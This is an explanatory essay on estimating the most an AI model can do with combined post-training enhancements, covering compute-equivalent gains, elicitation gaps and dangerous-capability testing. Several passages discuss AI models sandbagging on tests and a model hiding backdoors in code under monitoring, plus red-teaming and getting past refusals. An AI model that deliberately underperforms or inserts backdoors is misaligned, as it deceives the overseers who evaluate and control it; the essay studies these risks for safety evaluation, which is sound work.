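# Estimating the most an AI model could do with known enhancements combined

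## What is being estimated, and the two ways to estimate it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, gets most of its ability from one very expensive training run. People can then improve it on particular tasks by writing a better prompt, connecting it to a web browser, letting it attempt a problem fifty times and keeping the best attempt, or training it a little further on a narrow subject. Any technique that improves a model after its main training run is a *post-training enhancement*, and *elicitation* is using enhancements to get a model to show what it can do on a task. The problem is to estimate how capable a model becomes when people combine the best enhancements. This matters to AI safety mainly because developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but other people keep finding ways to enhance it for as long as it is in use.

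In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for security skills. Some of its tasks give the model the source code of a short program with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an over-long input spill into neighbouring memory, and ask for an input that exploits it. Meta's researchers accepted only a bare answer, with no room for reasoning, and GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, scored 0.05 out of 1. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, reran the test with the same prompt and got 0.02, or 0.20 when they took the best of twenty attempts. They then built a program that let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the target program in a debugger, and that checked automatically whether each attack had worked. With this program and no retraining, GPT-4 Turbo scored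 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten.

Stronger models show the same pattern. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 19% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that runs the same model on parallel lines of investigation, with tools and required rounds of review. That system solved 48%.

### Five kinds of enhancement

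In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted enhancements into five kinds. Several involve fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on a small set of chosen examples.

- Tools: the model learns, or simply gets permission, to call outside programs. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to look up answers with a web browser.
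- Prompting: a change to the text that goes into the model. In chain-of-thought prompting the prompt contains a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes out its own steps before it answers.
- Scaffolding: a program around the model that organises its work. AutoGPT, an early example, had GPT-4 split a goal into sub-tasks, rank them, store them in memory and carry them out one after another.
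- Choosing among solutions: the model produces many answers and a rule picks one. Majority voting submits the answer that turns up most often. Best-of-n produces n answers and submits the one that a separate scoring model rates highest.
- Better fine-tuning data: for instance, a model writes programming puzzles with solutions, a computer runs the solutions, and researchers fine-tune on those that work.

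Majority voting works only when separate attempts can produce the same answer, so it suits arithmetic better than essays. Best-of-n needs a judge to pick the best attempt, and a poor judge passes over good ones. Glazunov and Brand had a perfect judge because each attack either worked or didn't, which is probably part of why extra attempts helped them so much.

A *scaffold* (many engineers say "harness") leaves the model itself unchanged. As defined in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), it calls the model repeatedly, stores information between calls, and uses earlier answers to decide what to send next. The five kinds overlap here, because most scaffolds also supply tools and many choose among attempts. Adding the benefits of "tools" and "scaffolding" from separate studies may well count some of the same improvement twice.

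In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI separate gains from running a model with more computation, from the system around it, and from restricted assets such as classified data or government expertise. The older classification has no category for restricted assets, and most testers have no way to measure the gain from them.

### The curve linking training compute to performance

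*Training compute* is the total number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) used in a model's main training run. Large runs use 10²⁴ or more. Models with more training compute generally do better, and the relation is regular enough to draw as a curve, with benchmark score on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis. Each equal step to the right therefore multiplies the compute by the same factor.

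Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, drew such curves for six benchmarks from thousands of openly available models. At each level of compute, they estimated the score that about 98% of models do not exceed, rather than the average. An S-shaped curve fitted about as well as more flexible ones, with scores staying low for small models, then climbing, then flattening towards a ceiling.

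The curve converts a gain in benchmark score into a multiple of training compute, called the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG). If chain of thought lifts a model from 40% to 50% on some benchmark, the CEG is how many times more training compute the model would need to reach 50% without chain of thought. This makes gains roughly comparable across tests, such as mathematics and reading, whose percentage points have no common unit.

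The table is unreliable where the curve is nearly flat, because a point or two of score can correspond to an enormous factor, or to no finite factor if the enhanced model is already above the ceiling. The curve can also shift between generations of models. Zhang and colleagues found that the curves for four of their six benchmarks held steady, but the attainable score in mathematics kept rising at the same compute, and they warn that a new training recipe could raise the others too. Their curves also describe models that developers had already fine-tuned in various ways, so a researcher measuring one particular enhancement needs a curve for models that lack it.

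### The maximum, and the gap below it

*Maximum elicitable capability* is the best performance a model can reach on stated tasks with a stated set of enhancements, amount of effort and budget. Unless all of these are specified, the quantity has no definite value, because someone can nearly always spend more or try another idea. Goemans and colleagues call the absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target".

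Defined this way, the maximum belongs to the model together with whatever surrounds it, so it can rise even if the model itself doesn't improve. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, on questions about what the characters in a story believe. Its average accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91. Much of the gain came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code, and on one of the four benchmarks the best scaffolds could get the answers almost entirely from fixed rules. GPT-5.4-mini hardly became better at reasoning about beliefs, but a person who runs the scaffold gets far more right answers, which is what matters to someone worried about what people can do with a model.

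The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance a tester measured and the maximum. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability figure reported without its set-up describes only one test configuration. Such figures are common. In their audit of published evaluations, only about a fifth of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on or off.

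The gap is not always large. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, tested three models in three scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in which tasks the models solved. But all three scaffolds were ready-made, and one built for the purpose could still do much better. Elaborate scaffolds can also lower scores. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a scaffold called OpenCode slightly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one long-document task but cut it from 44% to zero on another. The maximum therefore comes from the best set-up for each task, which may not be the most elaborate one.

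### Why a score is a lower bound

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) base their case on the fact that a success establishes a capability, while a failure is weak evidence that the capability is missing. A score of 60% shows that at least one set-up reaches 60%. The claim that 60% is the maximum covers every permitted set-up, including those nobody has tried.

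Untried enhancements can matter a great deal, even simple ones. With Glazunov and Brand's own scaffold and twenty attempts, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored only 0.26. When they added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, the score rose to as much as 0.72.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, produced a bigger surprise in 2026. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs it with a plain scaffold so that comparisons between models are fair, and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record when the history grew long. OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old history rather than letting the scaffold delete it. The score on the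 same public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in July with 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported 95.5% with their scaffold against a published score of 30%, though they note that the comparison doesn't isolate what the scaffold contributed. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, then got 99.95% from Opus 5 with a simple loop, a log file and basic command-line tools (*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*). They seem to have used the 25 public games, which are probably easier than the official set (GPT-5.6 Sol got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard). The easier games may explain some of the jump, but it would be surprising if they explained most of it.

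In all these cases the early score was correct as a lower bound but nearly useless for estimating the maximum. A test alone establishes the maximum only when the model reaches the top of the scale. GPT-4 Turbo cannot score more than 1.00 on the buffer overflow tasks, but that limit comes from the scoring rule, and its maximum on harder tasks would still be unknown.

### What an upper bound needs

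Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, since there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has got the most out of a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a partial way around this. Testers ask what a particular person or group could get from the model, and have a stand-in at least as capable as that group try to get it. If a hundred full-time contractors fail to get a dangerous result, a lone terrorist with the same model and the same published methods would probably fail too. The bound depends on the test result and on a comparison of skill and labour, which is the part critics should examine.

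The two positions are closer than they look. Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse by humans, only the capabilities humans can elicit matter, and they doubt that testers will in practice elicit more than a well-funded state could. The Redwood analysis also has limits. No stand-in can match the whole research community, which will publish better scaffolds next year, so testers have to forecast improvements or repeat the test as methods advance. Repeating the test helps only while the developer still controls the model, because once anyone can download it, a finding that it is more dangerous comes too late to act on. Both positions also allow that a model might deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, which a skilled stand-in may not catch.

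### Two routes to an estimate

One way is to measure each enhancement separately, express it as a compute-equivalent gain, multiply the gains, and use the curve to find the score of a hypothetical model with that much more training compute. This takes little work because it can draw on published results, and it can cover combinations that nobody has assembled. But it assumes that an enhancement is worth the same factor whatever else is in place, which is doubtful when, say, chain of thought and majority voting correct some of the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues, who introduced the measure, left open how much enhancements achieve together. The estimate can be above or below the true maximum, so it is not a bound.

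The other way is *end-to-end elicitation*, which means building the whole stack of enhancements, running the model with it and recording the score. The score already reflects how the enhancements help or hinder each other. The work is slow and needs skilled people. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as part science and part craft, and says that methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. A team can only do this with a model that exists, and the result is limited by the team's ideas and budget. If the test is sound, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do.

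The choice between them depends a good deal on who needs the estimate. Forecasters want to know about models that no one has trained yet, so they can hardly avoid the arithmetic. Developers have the model and the engineers, and must choose safeguards before release, which favours building the stack. Outside evaluators also build the stack, with less time and often less access, and they worry most about underestimating what a skilled user could do.

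Regulators perhaps face the hardest version of this problem. Many of their rules apply to the few companies that can afford a large training run, and to the tests those companies do before release. But Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning behind an enhancement typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so someone who could not afford to train the model may still be able to push it past a danger threshold. Goemans and colleagues report that developers have begun to replace the question of what a model is capable of with the narrower question of what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time.

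## Deciding whose effort, which enhancements and which tasks the estimate covers

The most a model can do depends on its user's effort, budget and enhancements. A student with a chat subscription and an intelligence agency with a stolen copy of the model will get very different results, and both will probably get better results next year. Evaluators therefore have to specify the user, enhancements, tasks and date before measuring anything.

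### Fixing the actor, the enhancements, the tasks and the date

Actors differ in their skills, knowledge, money and access to the model. Access matters most when it includes the *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run and retrain it without permission. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and whether they can pay for more expensive methods, such as several copies of a model working together.

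How much an actor gains from repeated attempts depends partly on whether they can judge the answers. A beginner in biology who cannot tell a sound laboratory protocol from a flawed one gains little from fifty attempts, whereas someone testing a software exploit finds out at once which attempt worked. The same enhancement can therefore belong on the list for one actor and task and be nearly useless for another.

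A description of an actor can be short. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. The adversary understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for further training, can collect data in a harmful field and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The last condition matters because someone who could train such a model would have little need to download gpt-oss.

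It is harder to decide how much effort to assume. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends matching what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve given their resources and alternatives. Barnett and Thiergart explain that alternatives matter because skilled attackers may find it easier to do a job themselves than to coax it out of a model that is no better than they are. Attackers would invest much more if the model exceeded human ability or made attacks cheap to run at scale. This is a bit circular, because the effort to assume depends on the model's capability, which is what is being estimated. A cautious solution is to assume as much effort as the actor's resources allow, and to assume less only with evidence of how much effort such actors really make.

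Which enhancements the estimate covers depends largely on the access to the model it assumes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending queries and reading the answers), grey-box access (seeing some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words) and white-box access (seeing everything and being able to retrain). The paper is about outside testers, but the same categories fit attackers. Prompts, scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts need only black-box access, while fine-tuning needs the weights or a developer who offers it as a service.

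The list should also specify whether the actor may use other models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing one model at a time can miss an attacker who pairs a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at implementation. Other models can also contribute by writing scaffolds, as stronger models did for GPT-5.4-mini in Qian and colleagues' work.

A capability such as "hacking" is too broad to estimate, so the tasks need a definition too. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs, asks testers to define precisely what they are measuring and to state what they leave out. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that gets 60% on a set of security questions will probably get about 60% on more questions from that set. But real attackers do not take their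 problems from a test set. The definition should also include the scoring rule. An average over attempts estimates how often a user who tries once would succeed, while counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds assumes the user can recognise the success.

The date determines which scaffolds and training methods are available to the actor. Testers don't have to aim for the absolute ceiling. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines elicitation as bringing out capabilities to the level relevant to the tester's question, and the European Union's code of practice asks for methods that match the abilities of likely misusers.

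### What people could do, and what deployment might bring out

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* puts an upper bound on what a person could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or retraining a model. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* puts an upper bound on what the model might do because something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that testing did not. *Sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is a central worry in the second case.

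Both rely on a stand-in, which Redwood calls a *bounding adversary*. For a person, the stand-in is a *red team*, people who play the attacker. For a model, it is a version the developer has built to behave as badly as the original plausibly could.

Redwood's example is a model that writes a company's code and might hide backdoors in it, which are flaws that let an attacker in later. Redwood measures risk by the number of backdoors the model inserts over a deployment. Researchers set up programming problems with monitoring in place, and a red team prompts the model to attempt promising attacks. The researchers then conservatively estimate how many backdoors a real deployment would contain. The prompted model stands in for one that attacks on its own initiative.

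This kind of bound is harder to defend than a bound on people. Training the model to comply with every request probably removes a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance shows up on almost any harmful task in the training set. Sandbagging can be much narrower. Suppose a developer trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. A model that holds back only on a task about secretly cooperating with other AIs may never be trained on that task, and its low score there would look like inability. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned system might use its own abilities better than any tester can draw them out.

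Multiplying compute-equivalent gains and building the full stack are both ways to estimate what people could get from a model, but neither rules out sandbagging, where the model hides some of its capabilities. A specification should therefore either state that it assumes no sandbagging or describe separate evidence for that assumption.

### Choosing a stand-in

When the concern is human actors, a hundred contractors compare well with a lone terrorist in labour and skill. They have less of both than everyone who works on open models combined, but Redwood Research argues that they don't need to match that total, since both groups can read the same published research. That seems right as long as the red team is still working when a new technique appears, because a team that finished in March would not have tried a scaffold published in June.

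The amount of labour also depends on how long testers have, and outside testers often get very little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten testers working for five days put in fifty days of labour, which one determined hobbyist can match in ten weeks.

Better access can make up for some of this. Testers may have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart note that this advantage lasts only while attackers cannot get the weights. States are a harder case because their capabilities are classified, so nobody outside can check the comparison. If an estimate claims to cover states, the argument that testers can stand in for them is mostly guesswork.

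### Deployments that stay fixed and deployments that change

The comparison of labour and skill works for a *stationary* deployment, where the model and its surroundings stay the same, but most deployments change. As methods improve, a model that was safe to release can become dangerous without any change to its weights, so no stand-in can represent the whole research community over time. The attacker's skill hardly matters here, because even an unskilled person can download a better scaffold released next year.

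One of Redwood's replies is to forecast how much methods will improve. When a model only slightly improves on its predecessor, the Frontier Model Forum thinks developers may be able to use previously measured gains to estimate the new ones, though it advises caution in projecting how capabilities will evolve. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a simpler kind of forecast. Testers sort the model's failures by how easily someone could fix them, and count a run as a success if it failed only because of an easily fixed problem, such as the scaffold cutting off the task instructions. The score then approximates what the model could do with moderate further effort, although METR described its categories as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tested.

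The other reply is to re-test periodically. The developer divides a changing deployment into stretches short enough to treat as fixed, tests the model at the start of each one with the methods current at the time, and responds if the result is worse. This fails if methods improve a lot in the middle of a stretch, so the timing of re-tests has to follow progress in methods. But Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that companies' safety frameworks largely call for a new assessment after a training event, such as a finished round of fine-tuning, so a scaffold rewritten between assessments goes unexamined.

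In their argument, *W* is a model's weights, *C* is its scaffold and *V\*(W)* is the best quality of work that any scaffold could get from those weights. They assume that *V\*(W)* exists, and that changing *C* alone can enlarge the set of tasks the system can do. Freezing *W* then fixes *V\*(W)*, but the system can still improve towards it through changes to *C*. For example, an agent might write itself a script for running tests in isolation and reuse it later, and so get right some repairs that it previously couldn't check. They propose an experiment with one model and a series of richer scaffolds but have not run it. One model's ARC-AGI-3 scores rose as people wrote better scaffolds for it, which at least fits the second assumption.

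A better schedule would include re-testing after changes to the model and to what surrounds it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists changes in post-training methods, tool use and agent capabilities, and how the developer releases the model.

A bad re-test result can lead to tighter limits, new safeguards or withdrawal only if the model's weights are secure. If a copy gets out, a re-test may still be worth running to warn defenders.

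### The same model served, stolen and published

These considerations give quite different specifications for a single model, depending on where its weights are.

| Setting | Actors to cover | Enhancements on the list | How far ahead the estimate must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served through the developer's interface | Any customer, including those who get past the safeguards | Prompts, scaffolds, tools, repeated attempts, other models, and fine-tuning if the developer offers it | To the next re-test |
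| Weights stolen | The thief, and anyone the thief shares them with | All of these, plus unrestricted fine-tuning and the thief's private methods | From the theft until the model is no longer worth using |
| Weights published | Everyone | All of these, plus modified versions that other people share | From release until the model is no longer worth using |

In the served setting, the fewest enhancements are available, but there can be a very large number of users. METR cautions that even with strong guarantees against theft, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve, particularly when many users are trying. The estimate should normally assume that some of them will get past refusals. Wallace and colleagues did this for OpenAI's o3 by testing a version that complies with every request, as a proxy for a user who tricks the model or splits a harmful job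 into harmless-looking pieces. However, the developer can watch for misuse and limit or cut off access.

A thief who steals a model's weights can use the full list of enhancements but works in a smaller group, and no public community publishes improvements for that model. Methods transfer poorly between models, so the thief would have to redo some of the work. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who think determined states could already steal leading developers' weights. The developer may not learn of a theft for a long time, or ever, so an estimate meant to cover theft should start from the day the weights exist.

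An estimate for a model with published weights has to cover the most enhancements over the longest period. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users can trivially disable the safeguards shipped with such a model, researchers have already found versions fine-tuned for malicious work, and the developer can neither recall the model nor monitor its use centrally. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month. The estimate also has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. The period ends when the model becomes obsolete, because it adds little risk once attackers can get the same capability cheaply elsewhere.

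### A sample specification

The following specification is for a served model. Its figures are invented, and a reader can replace them.

> This estimate covers [model and version], served through its public interface, as of 1 December 2026. The actor is a group of up to five professional programmers with no training in security research. They have three months to work full-time and $50,000 to spend on running models, but they do not have the weights. They may use any prompt, scaffold or tool published by 1 December, any other publicly available model, and any fine-tuning the developer sells. We exclude unpublished methods, classified information and any other retraining. They get up to 50 attempts per task, and we assume they can get past refusals. The tasks are 60 exercises in writing exploits for known flaws in small open-source programs, none of which we used while tuning the scaffold.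 A task counts as solved if any attempt works, because the actor can check whether each exploit works. Eight security researchers stand in for the actor, and they have two months, $100,000 and a version of the model that does not refuse. We assume the model is not sandbagging. The estimate lapses on 1 March 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its tools or its usage limits, if someone publishes a clearly better scaffold for such tasks, or if there is reason to think the weights have leaked. It does not cover state actors, finding new flaws, or attacks on live networks.

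## Measuring one enhancement as a compute-equivalent gain

Anyone who wants to multiply the gains of the enhancements listed in the specification needs the compute-equivalent gain of each one. Davidson and colleagues calculate this gain in four steps.

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
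3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide. The gain is *C′/C*.

The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, which means they split compute between model size and the amount of training text in whatever way works best. It also assumes that the extra compute would go into additional general training, not practice on the test's subject. That training would improve a model at nearly everything, so a gain of 5 on one test doesn't mean an enhancement is as useful overall as five times the training compute. A calculator, for example, improves a model only at arithmetic.

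*C′* is hard to determine because it usually belongs to a model that nobody has trained. Training that model would cost several times as much as training the original, so researchers infer *C′* from existing models.

### Two ways to find C′ in published results

Davidson and colleagues took their scores from the papers that introduced each enhancement and ran no experiments of their own. Where they could, they looked for a small model with the enhancement that outscored a larger model without it. If the larger model used nine times the training compute, a model without the enhancement would need more than nine times the small model's compute to match its score, so the gain is above 9. This lower bound is most reliable when both models have the same design and training method.

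The lower bound on a gain depends on which model sizes the developer trained. Few-shot prompting (putting a few solved examples in the prompt) has a gain above 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Verification, a form of best-of-n in which a fine-tuned copy of the model rates 100 answers, also has a gain above 26, on a maths benchmark. The figures match because both come from comparing the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a version of 6 to 7 billion parameters, and the larger one took about 26 times as much compute to train. The true gains could still be very different, such as 30 for one method and 300 for the other.

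The alternative is to fit a curve to the scores of plain models of several sizes and read *C′* off it, which gives a point estimate instead of a bound. Davidson and colleagues used a log-linear curve, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points *b*:

*P(C) = a + b · log₁₀ C*

If the enhancement adds Δ points, setting *P(C′) = P(C) + Δ* and solving gives

*C′/C = 10^(Δ/b)*

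Training a verifier on human judgements of each step in a solution, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score on a maths benchmark by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher under the older method. The compute-equivalent gain from the better feedback is therefore estimated at 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Because the slope is in the exponent, a modest error in it can change the estimated gain a lot. LATS, an agent scaffold that tries actions, estimates how promising each one is, and explores the best, beat a simpler agent by 39 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5 with roughly ten times the compute, so the formula gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. With a slope of 20 points instead of 15, the gain would be about 90, and with a slope of 10 it would be about 8,000.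 Davidson and colleagues had only two data points for this slope and call the estimate very uncertain.

A straight-line fit rises without limit, while real scores flatten towards a ceiling. On one maths benchmark, the log-linear fit gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 million for a fine-tuned model with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues took numbers like that as a sign that the fit was wrong.

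### Toolformer

Toolformer shows how the bound works in practice and how much the answer depends on the task. It is a version of GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, and the fine-tuning added roughly 0.1% to that.

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, about 20 times as many as Toolformer. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so the gain on those tests is above 20. On question answering, it beat a version of Meta's OPT model that had about seven times Toolformer's compute, so the gain there is above 7. On translation, it showed no significant improvement even though it could call a translator, so the gain there is about 1.

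Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain depends on the test, so an evaluator interested in a task unlike any of the tests has little basis for choosing between 1 and 20. The estimates of more than 20 and more than 7 are also less reliable than they look, because GPT-J, GPT-3 and OPT are separate model families with different training data. If GPT-J was a better model for its compute than GPT-3, some of the estimated 20-fold gain comes from that rather than from the tools.

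### The 2023 figures and their costs

Davidson and colleagues collected figures like these for a range of enhancements. They also recorded the one-time compute used for any fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute, and how many times more computation the enhanced model uses per answer.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1× |
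| Memory retrieval (looking up similar text while writing) | Above 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1× |
| Few-shot prompting | Above 26 on SuperGLUE, lower on others | None | 5× to 50× |
| Chain of thought | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Tree of Thoughts (searching among partial solutions) | Not enough data | None | 100× |
| LATS agent | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80× |
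| Verification | Above 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200× |
| Step-by-step feedback for the verifier | About 8 on a maths benchmark | About 0.001% | 1× |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on self-written coding puzzles | Above 22 on a coding benchmark | About 0.04% | 1× |

The rows do not all start from the same baseline. Step-by-step feedback needs no extra compute to run because its baseline already has a verifier. The puzzle-writing model's gain of 22 is over a model with no fine-tuning for coding. Learning from a larger model can't help the most capable model, which has no larger model to learn from.

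Davidson and colleagues summarize the typical gain as between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks. Which cost matters depends on the user. If an enhancement makes a model 200 times as expensive to run, a company answering millions of questions would bear that cost on every one, while someone who wants one working exploit might barely notice it.

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because they describe models such as GPT-3 (2020) and Google's PaLM (2022), and several of the enhancements have since become standard in model training.

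### Chain of thought, estimated twice

The chain-of-thought figure in the table comes from PaLM, which Google trained in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the 62-billion model with chain of thought beat the 540-billion model without it. Google trained all three models on the same amount of text, so compute grew in proportion to size, and the compute-equivalent gain is about 9. On one letter-joining task, even the 8-billion model with chain of thought beat the largest without it, for a gain above 67. On most other benchmarks the improvement was smaller.

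Davidson and colleagues then made a second estimate from scores that Anthropic researchers had published for newer models on eight datasets. They fitted a line between models of 52 and 175 billion parameters and used it to estimate the gain at 52 billion. On seven of the eight datasets, the gain ranged from 1.2 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, to 2 on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a short passage.

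The eighth dataset, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, gave 0.05, a result Davidson and colleagues call meaningless. Chain of thought helped most on Aqua, raising the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but a value of 0.05 implies that it was as bad as removing 95% of the training compute. This happened because the larger model did worse than the smaller one without chain of thought, so the fitted line sloped downwards and higher scores corresponded to less compute.

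They explain the drop from 9 to between 1.2 and 2 by saying that the later datasets mostly involve less mathematics and the later models were probably better trained. Both changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Results from Zhang and colleagues support the mathematics explanation. They found that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge exam, models straight out of their main training run came fairly close to the best fine-tuned models with the same compute, but on competition maths they fell far short.

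### Why one number can be so far off

**Baselines that don't improve with scale.** Aqua is an extreme case of a flat curve, where *b* is close to zero. A high figure there may mean that the enhancement is good or that more training helps little on that test, and you need the raw scores to tell which. Zhang and colleagues found that the curves for models straight out of pretraining are often uneven. A step up in compute came with a lower score roughly 27% to 36% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with about 5% for their estimates of the best attainable score after fine-tuning. But when the enhancement is itself a kind of fine-tuning, step three has to use the more uneven pretraining curve.

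The three PaLM models were trained on the same 780 billion tokens (pieces of words), but later research found that training text should grow with model size. The largest model, with 540 billion parameters, had far too little text for its size, so it scored lower than a well-trained model with the same compute would have. This made it easier to beat and inflated the gain. If the small model is the badly trained one, the gain can be underestimated instead.

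The gain from an enhancement can depend on the size of the model. Chain of thought generally helps larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. This makes the gain ambiguous even in principle. Researchers can ask how much extra compute a plain model needs to match the enhanced one, or how much compute the enhancement saves at the same performance, and the two answers agree only when the gain is the same at every size. Suppose a plain model scores 40 at one unit of compute and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase, while an enhanced model scores 50 at one unit and gains 15. At ten units the enhanced model scores 65, and a plain model would need about 316 units to match it, so the gain is about 32-fold. But the plain model at ten units scores 50, which the enhanced model reaches with one unit, so the gain is tenfold.

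Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, deal with this by treating the gain as a function of compute. They studied training methods, not enhancements added afterwards, but they measured gains in the same unit. They trained small models to compare the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was worth 7.9 times the compute at a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives 352 times. Extrapolations this long are shaky, and a 25% change in the difference between the two designs' scaling slopes moved their estimate of all progress since the LSTM from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860.

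Measuring on small models can hide a gain. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that some training methods made their smaller models worse and matched the ordinary method only as the models grew. Gains can also shrink as models grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports on models trained on records of human games and tested on puzzles that ask for the right moves. Fine-tuning on the answers alone improved single attempts at every scale. With 16 attempts, the improvement shrank as the models got larger, while fine-tuning on worked reasoning did better.

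**Selective benchmarks.** Researchers who introduce an enhancement tend to test it where it does well. Davidson and colleagues kept the highest gain from the suitable pairs of models on each benchmark. This is reasonable for a lower bound but doesn't correct for the selection. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to correct for it by re-estimating the gains for an "average task". They put chain of thought at about 3, between the two earlier estimates, and Toolformer at about 7. They call the lower bound "soft" for the same reason, and admit that their adjustments involve a lot of guesswork and that the average task is ill-defined. I still expect their lower figures to be closer to what an evaluator would see on an unfamiliar task.

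A language model without a scaffold cannot run a chemistry experiment or play Minecraft, however much compute went into training it. For such tasks there is no *C′* at which the bare model matches the scaffolded one, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. This is why Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many scaffolds. The gap is serious because dangerous capabilities often depend on scaffolds. Tools accounted for part of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on the buffer overflow tasks, for example, and nobody can say how much training a model would have needed to reach the same score without them.

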